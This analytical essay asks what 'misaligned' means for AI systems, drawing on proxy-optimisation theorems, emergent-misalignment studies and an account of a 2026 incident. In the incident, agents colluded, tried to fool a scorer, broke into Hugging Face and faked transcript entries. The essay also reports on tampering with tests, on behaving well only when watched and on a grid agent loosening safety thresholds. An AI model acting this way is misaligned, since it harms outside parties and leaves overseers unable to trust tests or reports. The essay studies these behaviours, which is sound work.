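Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which is the hardest to measure. Their proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises the proxy, overall utility rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens if the proxy counts any other two of the four attributes.

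A smaller example, not taken from their paper, makes the calculation easier to follow. A school has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic and reading. The value of *x* hours of arithmetic and *y* hours of reading is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. The head teacher lets a program rewrite the timetable, but the program's score is the number of hours of arithmetic. The timetable starts with two hours of arithmetic.

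| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of reading | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The program gives reading no weight at any stage. Up to five hours of arithmetic, it improves the timetable, and the head teacher has good reason to be pleased. At eight hours the school is back where it started, and beyond that it is worse off. In the last row the children have 36 seconds of reading a week. The program's objective hasn't changed, and it doesn't penalize reading. The picker in Baker's model stopped when more work wasn't worth the effort, but effort doesn't limit the program.

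### How far reading can fall

The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which this kind of damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This roughly means that moving far enough in any one direction must eventually exhaust the resources or bring utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

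The timetable illustrates this but doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, which require utility to be defined for negative amounts, where the logarithm is undefined. An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* does meet them. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, with utility *x* + *y*, and let resources allow any combination for which 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> is at most 20. If neither can fall below zero, a system that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That lowers utility from 6 if it started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would push it there and utility would end at about −5.7.

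Neth concludes that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong. The theorem's result depends on the floor being low enough, and the floor may be high. He also thinks compactness is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Even with such a limit, the program could still ruin the school.

Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor now, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. Suppose the law requires the school to teach at least one hour of reading. The program will stop at nine hours of arithmetic and one of reading, with a value of 2.20, which is less than the original 2.77. If the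 law requires three hours of reading, the program will stop at seven and three, with a value of 3.04, and the school will be better off than at the start even though the program is badly designed. Neither Neth's condition nor the theorems show how soon the damage comes.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they are. At the school, the program could then fill spare hours with arithmetic but couldn't take hours from reading. This is harder when nobody can list everything the system should leave alone.

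The other is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how fast utility rises with it, relative to how fast it uses resources. Arithmetic starts with a sensitivity of ½ and reading with ⅛, so it makes sense to count only arithmetic for now. At five hours of each, both are ⅕, and the head teacher should stop the program. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revisions can guarantee improvement, but only if the system wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and lets them change its objective.

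Neth doubts that this helps much, because someone who could measure all the sensitivities would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest policy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. The head teacher can probably do that, although she may lose a year before she notices that the children can't read.

### Language models and their scores

Something like the rise and fall at the school also occurs in language models. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Großmann cites experiments published in 2023 by Gao and colleagues, in which stronger optimisation against such a proxy first improved performance on a gold-standard measure and then reduced it. The experiments used versions of GPT-3, which is now old, but they are direct evidence that more optimisation can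 turn a useful proxy into a harmful one.

Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the score, is often more comical than dangerous. Thorstad describes an agent in a simple test environment that lost reward for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most examples in the earlier literature are benign and that developers can usually correct the objective. They also cite 2026 reports of AI agents that modified unit tests, which are small checks of whether code works, to get better benchmark scores.

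Changing a test is a nuisance on a benchmark, but Marklund and colleagues imagine a case where the same behaviour is dangerous. A utility company has a coding agent maintain its power grid software, and rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and the tests people relied on no longer warn them of it.

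There has also been an incident outside a simulation, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Großmann refers to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which called the attack a "misalignment incident". The agents had recognised that the attack was not what people intended. One wrote that it was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". By the standard of the two railway agents, this was a serious misfit, because the agents could act on it against a real company.

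A developer can always rule out a particular failure once someone has found it. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for very capable systems, because there are too many possible failures to list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy must contain more information about people's preferences both as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable. If a designer lists acceptable outcomes for the system to fall back on, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, she needs to list about a million to expect one that is.

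The simplest version of the proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. People don't learn values like that; a child who learns not to hit her brother doesn't need a separate lesson for each of his friends. Marklund and colleagues also consider a system that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the amount of information needed would probably still be impractical. One of the main factors in the danger is whether a real system could do much better.

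### What Thorstad disputes

For a real system to do what the timetable program does on a catastrophic scale, its objective has to omit or badly undervalue something important, and pursuing that objective has to harm what was left out or undervalued. Such trade-offs are often realistic because resources are limited. The system also needs the power and the inclination to keep going well past the point where people would stop, and people have to fail to stop it in time. Thorstad mainly doubts that a system would have such an objective and be inclined to pursue it regardless of the harm.

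He accepts that designers will misspecify rewards to some degree, and that goals may misgeneralise, so that a goal that worked well in training produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. For example, one agent that learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks we can learn little about advanced systems from such examples, because many of them involve very simple agents. Language models have learned from text about nearly every area of human life, and any of them can explain why hoarding keys is pointless.

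In a well-known example, Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being such a system, then asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused, saying that its purpose was to reduce suffering and save lives. Thorstad takes this as a sign that advanced systems needn't interpret their instructions as crudely as a program that maximises a single number.

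The reply is some evidence of what the model understands, but much weaker evidence of what it would do after intensive training for a high score. A student can write an excellent essay on why cheating is wrong and then cheat in the exam. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the intended scope and carried on, so understanding what people want doesn't always prevent a system from doing something else. Thorstad could correctly answer that the attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, and that his argument is about degree. But the incident still weakens the suggestion that understanding people's intentions well will keep misfits small.

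Thorstad has a stronger reply to theorems that count possible goals. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open, and concluded that many AI systems would avoid being shut down. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he places on these four outcomes would make him prefer some crime to helping her. But he isn't lucky to have the values he has, because his upbringing didn't produce them at random. Training doesn't produce a system's values at random either. The same point applies to the railway theorem, which shows that a catastrophic value function could pass the test but not that training is likely to produce one.

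Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that misalignment in the weak sense will usually grow into the kind that threatens humanity. We can accept these reasons and still call the weak kind "misalignment". They show why someone who predicts a catastrophe must say how large the misfit will be, where it will lie and what the system will be able to do about it.

### When more ability makes things worse

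"Misaligned" conveyed a threat beyond "faulty", namely that a system may do serious harm by competently pursuing the wrong end or competently acting against its overseers. Jha and colleagues help to identify the first of these dangers by separating harms of misdirected competence from harms of incompetence. Their examples of incompetence include predictive policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data. Such software may do grave injustice, but partly because it is bad at its task. Fears of an AI takeover are necessarily fears of competence, since a system that can't plan can't take control. Both incompetence and misdirected competence can harm society.

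As with the devoted bookkeeper and the disloyal employee, extra ability tends to reduce harm from incompetence and increase harm from competence aimed at the wrong goal. A better translation program garbles fewer sentences. A timetable program that found cleverer ways past the head teacher's restrictions would leave the children with even less reading. Marklund and colleagues make the same contrast with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls it, it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

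Extra ability isn't always harmful, even when the objective is wrong. The timetable program only improved the timetable until it reached five hours of arithmetic, so a version allowed to move only three hours would have produced the best possible timetable. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about what people want can leave them better off than before, if the system's ability to optimise it is suitably limited. So an evaluator who finds a system useful at its present ability can't assume that a more capable version with the same objective will be more useful.

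A system can be dangerous in this way without being disloyal. The timetable program isn't on anyone's side, yet it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at its job. On the fit reading, "misaligned" also covers the garbled translation, so the word alone doesn't convey this danger. A speaker who wants to give a warning has to add that the system is competent and say what it is competent at. On the loyalty reading, she doesn't need to add this when the system is working for someone else, but she has no word for the timetable program.

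The program is also easy to stop. Once the head teacher sees what has happened to reading, she can delete it, because it has no model of her and so can't act to prevent it.

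## Whether the fit reading can describe a system that works against its overseers

Suppose the school replaces its timetable program with a cleverer one that has the same objective but also has a model of the head teacher. It works out that she would delete it if she saw how little reading was left, and it keeps her from finding out. Both programs leave the children with 36 seconds of reading a week, so both timetables miss what the school needs by the same amount. Yet the new program seems much worse, because it is working against her.

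This objection is harder for the fit reading to answer than the complaint that the reading makes misalignment trivial. People can answer that complaint by saying how large a misfit is and what the system can do. But a misfit is a distance, and it can be the same size whether or not the system is working against its overseers. However carefully the head teacher measures the gap between the timetable and her target, the result doesn't seem to include the fact that the program is resisting her attempts to close it.

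### Capability and intent

Defence analysts have a saying that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, written during the Cold War debate on disarmament. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Intent has no unit of measurement, so the formula isn't much use for calculation, but because the factors are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either factor is zero. A government can therefore stop frightening its neighbour either by giving up its weapons or by convincing the neighbour that it won't use them.

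The formula seems to count against the fit reading. Optimising power is roughly a system's capability, but misfit doesn't give us the other factor. The original timetable program fits its target badly but has no intentions towards the head teacher. So knowing only how powerful a system is and how badly it fits its target apparently leaves out one of the two factors that make it a threat.

However, both factors in Singer's formula are estimates. A government can't observe another government's intentions directly, so it judges them from evidence such as troop movements, speeches and broken treaties. Similarly, the head teacher's evidence is what the program does in different circumstances and anything she can learn by inspecting its code. Someone who favours the fit reading can record all of that too, but people can still dispute whether calling it intent adds anything to the record.

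Some writers add a word to "misaligned" when a system works against its overseers. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast of rapid progress at a company called OpenBrain, describes one AI system, Agent-3, as "Misaligned but not adversarially so" and its successor, Agent-4, as "Adversarially misaligned". Neither has properly internalised the company's written specification. Agent-3 is honest only about things that could be checked in training, but it mostly does its job and makes some effort to align Agent-4 with the specification. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them.

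These labels suit the fit reading, because "misaligned" alone means failing to match a written document, and the adverb adds the opposition. "Misaligned" can cover both cases without being defective, just as "late" covers guests who are late by accident and guests who are late on purpose. A loyalty reader can reply that the adverb marks the difference people act on. When OpenBrain's safety team suspects Agent-4, the team wants to shelve it and bring back Agent-3, even though Agent-3 is also misaligned. The story shows only how its authors use the words, and they say they are very unsure what goals such systems would have.

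### The inputs a system will receive

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes opposition from incompetence by defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI system trying to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudges a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

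He makes the same contrast with larger disasters. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A capable AI system that sought power would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it.

This definition of misaligned behaviour suits the loyalty reading, because only something with objectives can have problems with its objectives. But Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way of deciding whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. He suggests that people could, if necessary, stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended behaviour. That approach is close to the fit reading, with behaviour as the feature and the designers' intentions as the target.

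Carlsmith's definition doesn't make every misaligned system a threat, either. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. This misaligned behaviour could do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous because the system isn't trying to gain or keep power. He has to add "power-seeking" to pick out the systems he fears most, much as *AI 2027* adds "adversarially".

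Carlsmith also calls a system "practically aligned" if it doesn't engage in misaligned behaviour on any input it will in fact receive, and "fully aligned" if it doesn't do so on any physically possible input. He counts as inputs only information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a typed prompt. A system can therefore be fully aligned even if rewriting its internals would make it misaligned, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him a traitor. Practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs, as the alignment of two shafts is relative to a speed.

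These terms can describe the imaginary system that would kill everyone in the building if it could get away with it. If the company's safeguards ensure that it never receives an input on which it would misbehave, it is practically aligned but not fully aligned, because it would attack on some physically possible inputs. Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what people ultimately care about, but he would treat this system as a red flag. The company has to predict or control everything the system encounters, and one mistake might allow an attack.

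### Twenty failures in a thousand runs

One condition that can vary is whether the system is being watched. In an invented example, two AI systems each carry out 1,000 similar tasks. In half the runs, the system has clear signs that someone is watching, and in the other half it has none. An auditor later checks the records of every run and finds that each system failed 20 times.

| System | Failures in 500 observed runs | Failures in 500 unobserved runs | Overall failure rate |
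|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| Lopsided | 0 | 20 | 2% |

The systems are equally good if judged by the total, but an evaluator who saw only the observed runs would prefer the lopsided one. After 500 runs without a failure, she could say with 95% confidence, by a standard calculation, that its failure rate was below about 0.6%. Its failure rate when unobserved is 4%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that the system fails no more often when unobserved.

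Chance is very unlikely to explain the lopsided result. If the 20 failures had fallen at random among the 1,000 runs, the probability that all of them would be in the unobserved half would have been less than one in a million.

Someone who favours the fit reading can describe the difference between the systems without mentioning attitudes. She includes both halves in the range of conditions and sets a 3% tolerance for each half rather than for the total. By this standard, the even system is aligned and the lopsided one is misaligned.

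On this view, the objection wrongly treats misfit as a single distance, when a system's distance from its target can be measured in each condition. The thermostat's misfit is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but the disloyal employee's depends on who is watching, and it returns after the firm has tried to remove it. Measuring misfit across conditions and over time may therefore show that a system is working against its overseers, even though a single measurement would not.

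In *AI 2027*, people come to suspect Agent-4 partly because adding random "noise" to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. It is as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the alignment tasks badly.

A pattern like this doesn't prove opposition, though. An AI system may fail only when unwatched because the people watching it step in before it fails, or because they choose to watch the easier tasks. The evaluator can rule out these explanations by deciding at random which runs to observe and by not interfering.

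### Cars that passed their tests

People can also deliberately build such a pattern into something that has no attitudes. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

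EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. A week later, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reported that, according to EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

The cars behaved like the lopsided system, but in Singer's terms they supplied only the capability to deceive inspectors, and Volkswagen supplied the intent. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement by the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, an official calls using such a device "a threat to public health". The authorities penalised the company, but they approved modifications for many of the cars and didn't have to worry that the cars would resist.

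So a system can behave well only when observed, even if it has no attitude of its own. On the fit reading, the cars were aligned with the emissions standard in the laboratory and badly misaligned with it on the road. On the loyalty reading, they were neither, because cars don't take sides.

A loyalty reader can reply that the pattern still came from somebody's intent. If an AI system behaves the same way and its makers didn't want it to, perhaps the intent is the system's own. But training can produce the pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose a woman scolds her dog whenever she finds it on the sofa. She can do this only when she is home, so the dog may learn to lie there only when she is out. It wants to be comfortable, but it isn't working against her.

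Seeing how a system responds when its overseers change their methods would be more revealing. A week after its first notice, EPA announced that its oversight would include screening for defeat devices. The software in the cars could not respond to that, although people at Volkswagen could have tried to. If an AI system kept finding new ways to hide the same failures, the comparison with a car would be much less convincing. Its conduct would still be a pattern of misfit, but the simplest explanation might be that it was trying to avoid detection.

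### Predicting the next case

The loyalty reading's best answer here is that knowing a motive helps prevent harm, while a record of misfit describes the pattern only after the damage. Someone can record that the disloyal employee took the customer list, then the price list, then a draft contract. Once the firm learns that she works for its rival, it can connect thefts that might otherwise seem unrelated. It can also predict that she will take next year's product designs, which don't exist yet, and leave the stationery alone, so it can prevent the next theft.

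The fit reader can also make predictions by assuming that a pattern will continue. The lopsided system failed in 4% of its unobserved runs, so she might expect about 40 failures in the next 1,000 unobserved runs. But this method is reliable only if the new runs resemble the old ones, and it helps little if the system gets a different job. If knowing the system's motive would improve the predictions, people have a good reason to care about motives.

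Experiments can test whether something like a motive carries over from one kind of situation to another. In their blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues placed models in scenarios that gave them a reason to misbehave, but we also need to know whether misconduct at one task predicts misconduct at a very different one.

### From insecure code to bad answers

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples, meaning they trained the existing model further. It then gave misaligned answers to a broad range of general questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

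*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code, as a control, didn't have this effect. Neither did a second control, training on insecure code framed as educational, such as a flawed program for a teacher to show her class. If the model had learned only to write bad code, the reason for writing it shouldn't have mattered. The difference suggests the model learned something more like a disposition to harm its users, which could also affect its answers about other subjects.

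*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 13.4 on the paper's main alignment benchmark. The paper suggests that the model may treat handing over insecure code without a warning as a kind of deception, which could explain why deception increased the most.

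*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* obtained the same effect by training on incorrect advice instead of insecure code, in eight fields including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, apparently because of how the researchers generated it. Subtly incorrect advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously incorrect advice. That difference is too small to give much support to the loyalty reading, though its proponents might say that subtle errors look more like deceit and obvious ones more like incompetence.

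These results somewhat favour the loyalty reading. Someone who thought the model had acquired something like ill will would have expected it to give bad answers to questions unrelated to code, while an auditor who had only counted the vulnerabilities in its code would have had little reason to expect them.

But if these models bore ill will, we would also expect more misalignment than researchers have found. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and found the effect uncommon. It counted the effect as consistent only when two training runs both showed it at a statistically significant level. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however,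 tested two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models on eight questions, with 30 answers to each, and found that alignment scores fell in all four models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some models appeared aligned in standard evaluations but gave misaligned answers in contexts that resembled their training.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to predict some of the results without attributing a motive to the model. Before the narrow training, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. From these, they could predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the training. They call this a potential signal, so it needs more testing. If it holds up, an engineer could use activations to predict a model's conduct in new situations without deciding whose side the model is on.

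### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A motive helps us predict what a system will do only if the system acts on it fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The butcher's scales read 50 grams heavy every time, so their squared error is 2,500, all of it from bias. Scales that are equally likely to read 50 grams heavy or 50 grams light have the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance because their average reading is correct. Scales that are equally likely to read 20 or 80 grams heavy have an average squared error of 3,400, of which 2,500 comes from bias and 900 from variance.

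Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the butcher's scales, 1 for the broken ones and about 0.26 for scales that read 20 or 80 grams heavy. The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk.

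Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. But Hägele and colleagues found that even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

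Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

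Consistent and inconsistent errors need different remedies. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging would help someone with the broken scales, but the butcher's customers would still pay for an extra 50 grams however many times he weighed the meat. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical when an AI system acts in the world, because it may not be able to undo its actions and try again.

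They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For the systems and tasks they measured, this favours the fit reading. If a model does something different each time, knowing its motive, if it has one, won't help us much to predict what it will do next. Their method also needs a target, since bias is only defined relative to one. For open-ended questions about safety, where the target was unclear, they measured only variance.

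But this evidence is limited. The models date from 2025, and developers have since built much more capable ones, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer and gave the models no obvious reason to work against anyone. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks had well-specified objectives. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, bias will dominate as models become more capable. Such a model would be more like the timetable program than the broken scales.

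Occasional opposition can also look like inconsistency. Suppose the lopsided system's 1,000 runs were all attempts at the same task, with each success scored as 0 and each failure as 1. The target is 0 and the average is 0.02, so the squared bias is 0.0004 and the variance is 0.0196. Variance accounts for 98% of the error, the same share as for the even system. In the lopsided system's unobserved runs alone, the share is still 96%. A system whose error is mostly inconsistent may therefore still be working against its overseers.

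An evaluator could instead test whether supposing a motive improves her predictions. Suppose the lopsided system skipped a safety check in each of its 20 failures. From the failure rate alone, she would expect it to skip about 4% of the checks when nobody is watching. If she supposes that it wants to finish quickly, she can also predict that in a new job with no safety checks, it will sometimes skip other slow steps, but only when nobody is watching. If it does, she has correctly predicted behavior that she couldn't have predicted from the failure rate. She can still call the system misaligned because its aims don't fit her target, but she had to consider those aims to make the prediction.

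## How developers and evaluators apply the word, and proposals to split it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines "misaligned" in terms of a system's goals in one place but not in another. The summary of its chapter on loss of control describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". Later in the chapter, the report calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with such intentions.

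The definition that mentions goals leans towards the loyalty reading, and the one that mentions behaviour suits the fit reading, but a system will often count as aligned or misaligned under both. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Its behaviour conflicted with what the researchers wanted. We can also say that it had learned the wrong goal, but we don't need to mention goals to explain what went wrong.

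A system can have a propensity it has never acted on, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The imaginary murderous system has a propensity to kill even while the company's safeguards hold, so the behavioural definition can count it as misaligned without mentioning ill will.

Bengio and colleagues call an early version of a leading chatbot misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". The chatbot occasionally made threats, and one user reported a message that included "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour. On the loyalty reading, calling the chatbot misaligned would already mean it was against people, a question they leave to further evidence.

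Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Singer's formula for threat multiplied capability by intent, and these conditions replace intent with propensity. Bengio and colleagues also class loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, which they define as failures to operate as the developer or user intended. People don't normally use "malfunction" for disloyalty, such as an employee secretly working for a rival firm.

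### Misaligned strategies and misalignment incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. As it learned more, it concluded that the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A strategy can't be loyal or disloyal, so this phrase suggests that "misaligned" means a poor fit to a target, although the title applies the word to the models themselves.

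In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It also concludes that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment". This resembles the earlier distinction between misfit and optimising power. An agent that pursues a misaligned strategy for days may get into another company's computers, whereas one that gives up after an hour can't do much with it.

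METR's evaluators use the term "misalignment incidents". Großmann reads the working definitions of both METR and OpenAI as covering unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it does harm. An action is unauthorised if it falls outside a set of permissions, so that part of the definitions suits the fit reading. "Deceptive" is closer to the loyalty reading, at least if deceiving someone requires an aim.

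METR is also interested in motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that a METR study published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. For example, some agents escaped from test environments, and some fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind such conduct, how training produced them, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

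One can use the fit reading to identify an incident and still look for a motive to explain it. Similarly, a doctor can use a thermometer to establish that a patient has a fever, then look for an infection. The infection matters more than the temperature, but "fever" doesn't mean "infection", and the doctor would still call it a fever if she never found the cause.

Anthropic has used the word in a way that fits either reading. In a remark that Großmann quotes, the company notes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual systems naturally produces coordination. That could be true of loyal employees who get in one another's way, or of machine parts that each meet their specification but don't work together.

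### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.

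*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes findings from six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it.

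According to early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They also understand that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about. If so, an agent could have passed by just submitting its flag, and the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

Much of the evidence about the agents' aims comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Investigators know from this reasoning that agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of the test and joined it anyway. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* quotes one agent noting that the original task was an exploit challenge and "we've diverged". Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents objected on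 ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place.

These records are imperfect. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though they saw only small-scale faking. A chain of thought may also not show what caused an agent's behaviour.

### Four verdicts on the attack

Some agents on the message board worked together without permission but pursued the solutions that the test's designers had intended, rather than cheating. The table compares such an agent with one that joined the attack.

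| Standard | Shared work on an intended solution | Joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the assigned task | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Fit to the authorised scope | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Intent alignment | Unclear | Probably misaligned |
| Loyalty to OpenAI | Unclear | Not loyal, but perhaps not disloyal |

The easiest judgments are about whether the agents stayed within their authorised scope. OpenAI hadn't authorised them to communicate with one another or to enter another company's systems, and establishing that they did both doesn't require knowing what they wanted.

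The attackers' task was to exploit a particular weakness, and a passing test score was only a proxy for doing so. Trying to pass the test therefore doesn't show that they fitted the task, since an agent that fools the scorer fits only the proxy.

An agent that called the attack out of scope and then joined it doesn't seem to have been trying to do what OpenAI wanted, so it probably lacked intent alignment. Agents also tried to hide how they had got their flags, which would be hard to explain if they thought OpenAI cared about a passing score above everything else. The agents that shared honest work are a less clear case, because they may not have realised that OpenAI would object.

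Loyalty is the hardest standard to apply, because we have to ask whose side the attackers were on. They weren't working for a rival company. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, say that agents treated the message board as an authority, apparently equal to the developer's instructions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, then seems to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

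This looks like loyalty to the group, especially if loyalty means persisting even when it requires sacrifice. If it was, the attackers were like the employee who works for another firm, with their fellow agents as the other firm. But a general method of cheating would have helped them all, so they had a reason to cooperate even if they didn't care about one another. Some of the agents that took risks for the group also believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag, so they would have expected to lose little by volunteering.

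The attackers could also have been neither loyal nor disloyal to OpenAI, which is how Fletcher saw the dog that went after the burglar's steak. On that view, they had learned in training to chase scores without learning firmly enough where to stop.

Judging the attackers by task, scope or intent gives the same verdict, and only the verdict on their loyalty is seriously in doubt. The verdict on the agents that shared honest work already depends on whether we choose the task or the scope as the target.

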